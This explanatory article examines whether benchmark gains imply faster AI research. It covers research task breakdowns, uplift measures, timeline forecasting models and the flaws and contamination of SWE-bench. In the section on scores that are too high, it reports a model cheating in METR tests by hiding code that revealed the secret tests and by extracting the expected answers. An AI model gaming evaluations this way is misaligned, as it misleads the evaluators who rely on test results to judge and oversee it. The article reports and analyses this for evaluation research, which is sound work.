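# Benchmark performance and research productivity: why capable AI systems might not yet speed up their own improvement

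## What would it mean for AI to speed up its own improvement?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making better AI models, from choosing research questions to running training and analysing the results. Until recently people did nearly all of it, but AI models now do a growing share. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) cites a Google company figure that AI models were writing half of its new code by early 2026. Researchers at OpenAI also use AI models to monitor training runs and find faults in the company's computing systems.

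If better AI models speed up the R&D that produces their successors, each improvement helps bring about the next. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Some of them expect it to lead to an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid progress once AI systems do all the research themselves. Chan and colleagues are more cautious, saying that at least some speed-up is plausible but that a shortage of computing power or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could dampen it.

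Much of the evidence in this debate comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. Scores have risen very fast. Whether this is a reason to expect faster AI research depends on what the research involves and how much of it the benchmarks measure.

### The software behind a model

A language model is mostly an enormous set of numbers, called weights. No one writes these by hand; a training program adjusts them repeatedly as it processes huge amounts of data. So when people talk about an AI model improving its "own codebase", they mean that one model helps to change the company's software and data, which the company then uses to train a later model. The phrase "self-improvement" can therefore mislead, because it suggests a program that rewrites its own code.

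That codebase has several parts. Data pipelines collect text, remove the junk and convert the rest into a form the training program can read; some also produce artificial examples. The training code defines the model's structure and the rule for adjusting its weights, and it splits the calculation across thousands of chips. Evaluation code contains test tasks and programs that grade the model's answers. Serving code runs the finished model for customers and the company's own researchers. The experiment infrastructure supports all of this by sharing out chips among teams, saving copies of half-trained models and recording what happened in each run.

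Reading a change to this code rarely shows whether it will make the model better, so someone has to test it. Typically a researcher trains one small model with the change and one without, compares the two, and repeats the comparison at a larger size before the change goes into the main training run. Most ideas fail during this testing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's research as a labour-intensive process whose goal is to get a new improvement into one of its core models, and warns that a failure at any step can hold up everything else. The experiments also use computing power, or "compute", which is scarce. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that compute is essential for the experiments that lead to progress as well as for the big training runs.

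### Six phases of the work

Economists who study automation usually break jobs down into tasks. For the American economy they rely on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations, but its entries are far too broad for studying AI research. One task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything they do. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, published by Epoch AI in June 2026, lists over sixty narrower tasks, which Epoch's researchers drew from the literature and their own brainstorming. OpenAI has since used the list to sort the work its researchers give to AI.

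The tasks fall into six phases. For example, a team might suspect that its training data contains too many near-identical web pages, and that removing them would give a better model for the same compute.

1. **Decide** what to work on and where to put resources. The team's manager has to choose between giving next month's chips to this idea and giving them to a rival one.
2. **Design** the research and the engineering. A researcher specifies two small training runs that differ only in the data, and fixes in advance how large a gain would count.
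3. **Build** the code and datasets. Someone writes the filter that finds near-identical pages, and runs it to produce the cleaned data.
4. **Run** the training, the tests and the hardware. An engineer watches both runs and steps in when one goes wrong.
5. **Analyse** the results. The cleaned data gave a slightly better model, and the team must work out whether the filter caused the gain or whether it was luck.
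6. **Communicate** the findings. A researcher writes a memo for the people who control the main training run.

Outsiders probably underrate the fourth of these, since running a program sounds easy. The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* describe how the team behind OPT-175B, a large language model from Meta, spent much of its day watching graphs and reacting to them. They paused unstable runs, went back to saved copies, lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) when the graphs looked risky, and replaced faulty machines. The notes also recommend a "canary" run on real data under strict limits, so that a fault shows up before it wastes days of compute.

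When a benchmark score goes up, a list like this helps readers see which of the sixty-odd tasks the improvement covers. Many coding benchmarks are relevant to the building phase but have little to do with deciding what to build. Epoch AI acknowledges that the list has a weakness, which is that it describes how people do research today. AI systems might have no use for memos, for instance, or might develop better models in ways that look nothing like the present workflow.

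### Assistance and full automation

"AI does AI research" can mean very different things. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The grades in between matter most at present. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 3, AI does large parts of the task, and the person still makes the decisions and combines the results. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and the person corrects and approves the work. Epoch AI's researchers call their ratings quite subjective, but nobody has a better scale yet.

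In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. For now, people at the company set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

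The usual measure of AI assistance is uplift, which is how much more a person achieves in the same time with AI help than without it. A researcher with an uplift of 1.5x gets 50% more done in a week. Someone can have an uplift of 5x at writing code but a much smaller one over the whole week, because they also spend time in meetings, waiting and thinking. Uplift stops making sense under full automation, because there is no person left to help. The relevant measure is then how many copies of the AI researcher the company can afford to run around the clock.

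AI could substantially accelerate a company's AI research and development before fully automating it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and wrote that the report's argument missed this possibility.

Recursive self-improvement is also a matter of degree. It already happens in a weak sense, since today's models help to build tomorrow's, but whether this makes progress accelerate is an open question. Progress would accelerate if, for example, a company took twelve months to make one improvement, then used each better model to make the next improvement of the same size in nine months and the one after that in seven. But improvements also tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If the extra difficulty cancels the extra help, each improvement still takes twelve months, however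 much work the models do. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein raises the related concern that progress depends on compute and data as well as labour, so even a vast increase in research labour might leave a company waiting for the other two.

### How capable the models are

Leading AI systems do well on difficult tests, so poor test results are not the reason to doubt that they speed up their own improvement. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scores 98% on the fourth and hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. Results are lower, though still rising, for operating a computer through its screen. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark of this skill, OSWorld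 2.0. GPT-6 Astra is no longer the strongest public model. By November 2026, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale that combines many benchmarks into one number per model.

A model that only answers questions could not do much research. To train another model or repair a program, it has to act, look at the result and act again. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to work through many steps in this way. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Agents' test results depend on both the model and the scaffold, but a good scaffold cannot make up for a weak model. Rein told AXRP that GPT-2, a model from 2019, failed completely when METR's researchers put it into the kind of loop they use for recent models.

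The percentage of tasks an AI agent solves is an awkward measure because it depends so much on which tasks the test's designers picked. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed another measure, the time horizon. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks. The easiest tasks, such as picking out from a few file names the one likely to hold a password, took seconds. Writing a short script to process a small table of data took minutes. One of the hardest tasks, repairing a neural network after someone had scrambled part of it, was about eight hours' work for a specialist. The researchers then gave the same tasks to AI agents, which do well on short tasks and worse on long ones. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion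 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, which is shorter.

A time horizon of five hours refers to how long the tasks take a human expert, not how long the agent works. It applies only to the kind of task in the test, mostly software, so it does not mean that the agent can do half of everything a person does in five hours. For tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking, METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. Even for software, the margin of error has historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so if the measured horizon is five hours, the true value might be two and a half hours, or ten.

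### From a test score to faster progress

The argument that strong benchmark results foretell faster AI progress runs through four links:

1. A model gets a high benchmark score.
2. It succeeds at real tasks in the company's own code.
3. The company's researchers become more productive.
4. The pace of AI progress goes up, meaning that models improve more per year than they did before.

Any of these can hold while the next one fails. Suppose the team with the near-identical web pages has a model that scores 95% on a programming benchmark, where every task comes with a full description and an automatic check. The team asks this model to write its filter. The company's data contains thousands of versions of the same computer programs, which look like duplicates. An earlier team kept them on purpose, but the only record of that decision is an old chat thread. The model's filter runs without errors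 and deletes them all, and the next model is worse at programming, even though the benchmark score was accurate. A similar gap appears in real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that six models tried Epoch AI's own work tasks and none met the standard the organisation sets for employees, including the two that lead its index. However, those tasks came from a research group, not a company training frontier models.

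Even if the agent gets the filter right, the researcher may gain almost nothing. Writing the filter by hand would have taken a day. With the agent, explaining the job takes half an hour, and checking that nothing valuable has gone missing takes the rest of the day. If the checking is quick, the researcher might use the free afternoon to have the agent write three more filters that nobody needs, which produces more code but doesn't speed up the research. Kwa has made the same distinction about Anthropic's figures, arguing that far more code need not mean an equal uplift for the people producing it.

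Suppose, finally, that the agents are reliable, checking is easy and every researcher at the company has an uplift of 2x. Together they used to prepare twenty good experiments a week, and now they prepare forty, but the company's chips can run only twenty. Unless the researchers get better at picking which twenty to run, the models improve no faster than before and the queue grows. Compute has become the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole process.

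Real cases will rarely be this simple. A link can hold partially. For example, a 2x uplift might raise the pace of progress by a fifth. The interesting disagreements are about how much of the gain carries over. An agent can also be useful without being reliable. If it fails half the time but the researcher can spot the failures at a glance, the researcher still benefits overall.

It is just as risky to start from the end of the chain and infer from faster progress that AI caused it. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress was running at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But models can improve faster because a company bought more chips or hired more people, with no help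 from AI. A faster pace is evidence of AI speeding up its own improvement only after someone has worked out how much of it came from those other causes.

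## How do forecasters get from benchmark scores to faster AI research?

Forecasters who expect AI to speed up AI research usually argue from what the research consists of. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. AI research is largely engineering, meaning the work of writing, running and repairing software.
2. Benchmarks contain a fair sample of that engineering.
3. So a model that passes the benchmarks can do the engineering in a real company.
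4. So research speeds up.

The third step fails if the benchmarks leave out something the work needs, and the fourth fails if something other than engineering was slowing the research. Few critics dispute the scores, and most of the disagreement is about which steps to accept.

### Eight researchers in 2024

Owen (2024) put the question to eight AI researchers in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, published by Epoch AI. Their answers support the first step, at least when work is measured in hours. They considered choosing hypotheses and planning experiments very important but spent little time on either. Coding and debugging took much more time, even for senior researchers. All eight expected engineering to be the main thing AI would automate over the next five years.

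Owen then showed them test tasks still under development. In one, an AI agent had to replace a language model's attention mechanism (the part that relates each word to the others) with one that needs less computation, retrain the model a little and measure the result. In another, it had to fix a fault in code that runs several operations on a chip at the same time. Six of the eight said that an AI able to do such tasks alone would automate a substantial share of their working hours, and one put the share at 60%. The other two said that their real work was more open-ended and that passing the tests would mean little.

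The researchers also listed what AI still lacked, including reliability. If an agent tries out a method from a new paper and reports that it doesn't work, the researcher can't be sure whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. Most research ideas fail, and the researcher would have this doubt about every failure, even with an agent that gets it right nineteen times in twenty.

Six of the eight doubted that AI would pass such tests in the near future. Owen did not name the tests, so nobody can look up how today's models do on them, but results on comparable ones have risen enormously. Jack Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, an essay from May 2026, collected these:

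| Test | What the agent does | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fixes real faults in public software projects | about 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Reproduces a paper's results from its code | about 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-bench | Enters past machine-learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
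| Anthropic's training task | Makes a small training program run faster | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) |

For the last of these, a person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. One of CORE-Bench's creators has declared the benchmark solved.

### Clark's case for automated research

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks it at least 60% likely that, before 2029 begins, some AI model will plausibly be able to build its successor without human help. He has a stake in the subject, but he built his case from public information.

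Clark's argument depends heavily on the first step. In his account, AI advances mostly because people enlarge part of a working system and fix what breaks, and very little of this work requires brilliance. The tasks are also short. Cleaning data or launching an experiment might take a person a few hours, and by early 2026 the best models had a time horizon of about twelve hours. He thinks an AI that did only this kind of work could still improve itself, though more slowly than one with new ideas.

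Clark acknowledges that new ideas are the weak point. Every few years someone finds an insight that shifts the whole field, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In May, Clark thought AI could not yet do this. His best evidence to the contrary was weak. A team had run a Google model on about 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it produced 13 solutions, one of which the team found mildly interesting. Clark concluded that AI could perhaps automate all of AI engineering, but that it was not yet clear how much of AI research it could automate.

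By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. That makes it hard to argue that AI models cannot have new ideas, but Clark had already warned that mathematics might be unusually well suited to AI.

The PostTrainBench row doesn't fit neatly in the table. In this test, agents train existing small language models further. The best agents scored 25% to 28% in spring 2026, while the versions human researchers had made scored 51%. Of the tests Clark cites, PostTrainBench is among the closest to actual AI development, and it is the one where agents were furthest behind people.

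### Users who saw less improvement

Some people who used the models every day in early 2025 rejected the second step. AI companies tune their models to raise benchmark scores, and they can only do this for abilities that someone has found a way to measure. Other abilities don't get this attention, such as noticing which part of a messy situation matters or asking a question instead of guessing what the user meant. Users can see that the models lack these abilities, even if nobody knows how to test for them. On this argument, we can't infer from fast-rising scores that everything else is improving equally fast, because we should expect the measured abilities to improve first.

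I would not draw a firm conclusion here, though, because fast coding can be useful even without judgement. If a research team has far more promising ideas than it has time to try, an assistant with no judgement still helps as long as it writes the code for the next experiment.

In March 2025, the founder of a start-up that used AI models to find security flaws in software made a blunter complaint. A new model in mid-2024 had made the product much better, but the models released over the next nine months or so made almost no difference to the number of flaws the company found, even though their benchmark scores kept rising. Other founders described the same thing. One problem was that the models often reported "potential" problems even when told to report only real ones. The founder's account contradicts the third step, even though the founder would have profited from better models. But it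 is one person's experience with models that are now very old, and customers have since found plenty of use for AI at work. Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

However, there is still a gap between passing a test and doing the job. METR's *Notes* record its March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' solutions that pass SWE-bench's automatic check. Charles Foster of METR had made a similar point about RE-Bench, METR's own test of AI research skills. He said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that there was a big gap between the benchmark's self-contained, easily checked problems and what AI R&D would need.

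In the same article, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, objected to the fourth step. He said that automating the research effort would be useful but would not produce enormous progress by itself, because companies also need chips and energy to test their ideas. Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions and takes the possibility seriously, called limited compute the strongest objection to it. He thinks AI might overcome this limit by finding ways to do more with the same chips.

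### From a time horizon to a date

A forecast with numbers has to say how much each step contributes. The best-known attempt comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who in April 2025 published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Their later model, which they describe in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), makes the conversion like this:

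1. **Time horizon.** The forecasters take METR's time horizons and extend the trend. They tie it to "effective compute", which is the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it, so that the trend bends if companies can no longer buy chips as fast.
2. **Automated coding.** They guess what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's entire coding staff. They call such an AI an automated coder.
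3. **Research taste.** An automated coder gets experiments running sooner but doesn't choose better ones. Choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results is a separate skill, research taste, which in the model also improves with effective compute. When it matches that of the best human researcher, the company no longer needs human researchers.
4. **A multiplier on progress.** Coding speed, taste and the compute available for experiments together set how fast the software improves. Better software means more effective compute, and the calculation goes back to the first step.

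The group uses benchmark data mainly for the first step and says that many of the values in the other steps are intuitive guesses. For the second step, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, at first required an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. A few months later he lowered this to one year because a new model had impressed him.

The forecast depends most on whether each doubling of the time horizon comes sooner than the last. Kokotajlo thinks it does, since an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon. If he instead assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of time and changes nothing else, his forecast for an automated coder moves five years later, to 2034. The data can't yet settle which assumption is right, so the forecast is a weak basis for any particular date.

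The group's previous model, from the time of *AI 2027*, gave dates three to five years earlier than this one. About two years of the difference came from how it treated AI's help before coding was fully automated. Its developers had unintentionally built in the assumption that a lasting 2x uplift in software research would double the rate of improvement forever, as if improvements never got harder to find. Another year came from leaving out the compute that experiments use. Both mistakes overstated how much a gain in researchers' productivity would speed up progress.

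In the newer model, even full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion. Each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before when improvement comes from research taste alone and the model uses the middle settings of Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster instead.

By August 2026 the group had grown unhappy with time horizons as a starting point. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred coding uplift, which is closer to what they want to forecast. The simplest version of their method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2x, so the gain over working without AI is 1. He put the gain's doubling time at five months and the uplift from an automated coder at 20x, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast is for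 the middle of 2028.

That avoids the puzzle about infinite time horizons but requires a good measurement of uplift, which doesn't exist. The five-month figure rests partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift, and the forecasters think those estimates are probably too high. The forecasters were reassured that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates. This is mild reassurance at best, since the same people chose the uncertain numbers in all three.

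### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa of METR thought the AI Futures Model was too complicated, with 33 parameters, and too sensitive to the time horizon. He built a model with eight parameters, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It doesn't use time horizons or treat research taste as a separate skill.

The central quantity is *f*, the fraction of AI R&D tasks that AI has automated. People do only the tasks that remain, so the same staff can spread themselves over less work, and their labour goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as far. Automating half the tasks doubles it, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. Research output then depends on labour and compute together:

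research output = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ

Here *L* is the number of people, *C* is compute, and the exponents α and ζ set how strongly research output depends on each. Kwa's range for α is low. If α is 0.2, multiplying labour by 100 raises research output only about 2.5 times, unless the company also gets more compute. As the software improves, the same amount of research output improves it less.

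The share of tasks automated, *f*, in turn rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. Kwa assumed that AI had automated between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026, that software was getting five times more efficient each year, and that compute was growing 2.6 times a year. Together, the last two make effective compute grow thirteenfold a year. Near the middle of his range, each seventeenfold increase in effective compute raises *f* by one step, from 38% to 62%, then to 82%, 92%, 97% and 99%. At that pace, the five steps take about five and a half years, so *f* reaches 99% in 2031. Kwa's simulations, in which compute growth slows after 2029 and improvements get harder, give a median of 2032.

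This date depends mainly on how much more capable AI has to become to move up a level and how quickly improvements get harder to find. Kwa found that both assumptions would have to be unfavourable to push the date past 2036. Several of his other choices are deliberately cautious; for example, AI never automates everything. But he spent only about fifteen hours on the work and calls the input values educated guesses. He also saw no practical way to test the model on the past, because there was so little automation before 2025. The curve relating AI capability to automated tasks expresses the third step of the original argument mathematically, and no experiment has yet measured its slope.

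### How past forecasts have done

For the past year and a half, forecasters' usual error has been to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, were among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

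Todd's forecasts were higher than most, but he predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of the year, but it did so in April.

This is a good reason to distrust a forecast that benchmark scores will soon stall. It is weaker evidence about AI research, since Todd mostly scored benchmarks and revenue. The cautious forecasters have been right so far about the wider economy, since neither GDP nor employment has changed much. The AI Futures Project found a similar split when it graded *AI 2027*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*) put measured progress at about 65% of the speed in the scenario, and later raised this to 75%. In its August update, the group noted that uplift was much further behind than the other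 measures, partly because it had lowered its estimate of where uplift started.

METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which would put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. They all now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress. METR's report was the biggest single reason they changed their forecasts, so the new date depends heavily on a rough estimate.

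OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 now looks late by comparison. Erdil remains much more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. In 2025 he also said that models were very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering on their own. That is no longer true, but his point about compute doesn't depend on how well the models code.

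## What do benchmarks leave out of real work?

Forecasters who reason from benchmark scores assume that a model which passes the tests can do similar work in a company. Knowing how designers build and score benchmarks helps in judging that assumption. SWE-bench Verified is a good example because it was long the standard test of programming ability, and AI companies routinely reported scores on it when launching new models.

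### From a bug report to a score

The tasks come from twelve open-source Python projects. When users of such a project find a fault, they post a report. Eventually a programmer fixes the fault and adds tests, which are short programs that check the fix. For each task, the benchmark's designers took one of these reports and restored the project to its state just before the fix. The agent reads the report and changes the code without seeing the tests.

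OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression 2x/(x − 1). The hidden test runs kernS on the same expression and checks the answer. Other hidden tests check that the agent hasn't broken things that worked before the fix. The agent solves the task only if it passes every test of both kinds, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

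OpenAI released the Verified version in August 2024 because many tasks in the original benchmark were unfair. In one, a user had reported that the software ignored a setting. The hidden test required a warning in the exact words the project's programmers had chosen in a later discussion, which the agent could not see. OpenAI worked with 93 programmers to review 1,699 tasks, rejected 68% of them and kept 500 of the rest. The score of GPT-4o, one of its models at the time, rose from 16% to 33%, so the original benchmark had understated the models' abilities.

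Most of the 500 tasks are small. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45. Epoch AI has pointed out that the benchmark mainly measures whether a model can fix simple bugs in a few well-known projects.

### Why the scores stopped separating the best models

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59% of these, despite the earlier review. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned. Others checked for fixes to two faults besides the one described.

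About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved all the other tasks but none of these would score about 84%. The leading models already scored close to that, so a difference of a point or two between them was weak evidence of which was better at programming.

But scores rose above 84%. The 93.9% in Clark's essay, three months later, is possible only if the model passed about fifty of the flawed tasks. A strong model might guess some of the missing requirements from the surrounding code, and it might also have memorized the answers.

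### Scores that are too high

The twelve projects are public, so AI companies' training data is likely to include the fixes. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had thought almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the report did not ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced this setting and that the hidden tests would check for it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix down to the line numbers from only the task's identification number. Every leading model OpenAI tested had memorized at least some tasks.

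OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on the new benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct solutions, while others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. Because these errors can raise or lower a score, nobody can correct it by adding or subtracting a few points.

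A model can also score unrealistically well on a benchmark without having seen any answers. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program grades the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to good grades. Any task that a program can grade is suitable for this, including most benchmark tasks. Kwa explained in a January 2026 note for METR that this is hard to avoid, because automatically graded tasks will overestimate real-world performance at least somewhat unless they are more realistic than the exercises AI companies build for training.

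Models also sometimes cheat by raising their score without achieving what it was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

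METR normally counts such attempts as failures. It also calculated the model's time horizon in two other ways:

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | far outside the range the tasks can measure |

The first figure is probably too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. The last includes credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

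The choice greatly affects how the model compares with its rivals. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while either of the other figures would suggest a huge jump. METR thought a huge jump unlikely and concluded that the model could not fully automate AI R&D, but it based both judgments on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

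Even results obtained honestly have become less reliable, because few of METR's tasks are still hard enough to test the best models. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had shortened its time-horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Kwa advised taking such intervals literally.

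### Passing the tests and being acceptable

Even if an agent passes a benchmark's tests without relying on memorized solutions or cheating, the software's maintainers might still reject its work. Maintainers read each change proposed to an open-source project and decide whether to accept it. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 solutions written by five AI models. Most of these solutions had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 solutions by human programmers, without knowing which solutions were written by humans and which by AI.

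METR included the human solutions to measure how strict the maintainers were. The projects had already accepted all of them, yet the maintainers now accepted only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. This gap is the basis for METR's finding that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests.

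The reasons varied in seriousness. Some solutions worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else, or passed the tests without fixing the reported fault. An AI researcher may not care about ugly code in a script for a single experiment, but an unnoticed bug can ruin the result. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in the style and quality of the code.

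METR warned against taking the study as proof that agents can't do acceptable work. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually get feedback and revise. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The study also covered only a fifth of the benchmark's tasks, and its newest model dates from September 2025. But the maintainers were lenient in one respect, because METR asked them to overlook that the agents had written no tests.

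A rejection matters little if the agent can fix the problems after a comment or two. METR's study did not measure this, but METR suggested that a future study compare how long agents and people take to reach an acceptable solution.

### Knowledge that builds up over months

A fair benchmark task has to contain everything the agent needs, but real work rarely does. Kwa's note describes METR's tasks as isolated and mostly well defined, and none requires prior knowledge of a particular company's code. METR set the length of each task by how long it took skilled professionals, but Kwa thinks top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster. If those engineers need half the time, an agent with a time horizon of ten hours has a horizon of only five hours relative to them.

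METR also has no tasks in which the agent exchanges messages with a person, though most human projects that last for months involve working with colleagues. Kwa therefore sees no right answer to what a three-year time horizon would mean. It could describe an agent that does a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or one that does it without any. This ambiguity is a problem for forecasts like Kokotajlo's, which rely on time horizons of a year or more.

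The programmer Edward Yang (ezyang) gave an example in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* in January 2026. Someone asks an agent for a small calculator program. If the agent also builds tests and crash reporting, the user will be annoyed. But if the user plans to release the calculator to the public, leaving out the tests would be negligent. The request is the same in both cases, and a senior engineer can tell from the situation which one applies, while an assistant mostly follows the instructions.

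Yang argues that a more intelligent model wouldn't necessarily solve this, and neither would telling the model to behave like a senior engineer. The example is a very experienced engineer who joins a company to lead a project lasting several years. This engineer would begin by reading the code and documents, talking to people, and doing some small jobs to learn how things work, rather than start programming on the first morning.

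Yang considered three ways an AI agent might get the same knowledge:

1. The user writes it all down. This might work, but somebody has to do it again for every project.
2. The agent goes and finds it. Some of the knowledge is only in people's heads, so the agent has to ask them, and colleagues don't expect a coding tool to ask about the company's priorities for the next six months.
3. The agent keeps learning on the job, as an employee does. It would then face some of the same delays as an employee. It can't learn from releasing a feature until somebody releases the feature.

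Yang expected METR's trend to break once tasks need more background than a scaffold can supply. METR's tasks can't test this prediction well because they need so little background.

There is better evidence that agents can do very long tasks when the instructions are complete. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, an agent has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the code. The agent can run the copy to check what its version should do. Tom Adamczewski, who developed the benchmark, said on Epoch AI's podcast that agents had rebuilt a program whose original code was about 16,000 lines long. He guessed that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI, though nobody had timed it. He had meant the benchmark to be very hard, but agents could already do many of the tasks before its release.

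These cases suggest that the length of a task is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. An agent that can rebuild a huge program from a complete description may fail at an afternoon's work if only a colleague knows the important facts. Some jobs in AI research can be completely described, such as making training code faster without changing its output. Working out why an experiment failed depends much more often on facts that only a colleague knows.

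### A research group's own tasks

An alternative to benchmarks is to give AI models the work that employees actually do. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried this with parts of his own job, and the agents failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the idea to five kinds of work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics.

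Hong and colleagues graded the results with a rubric, a list of what they would expect from an employee's work on the same task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. In the October 2026 round, the best of the six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

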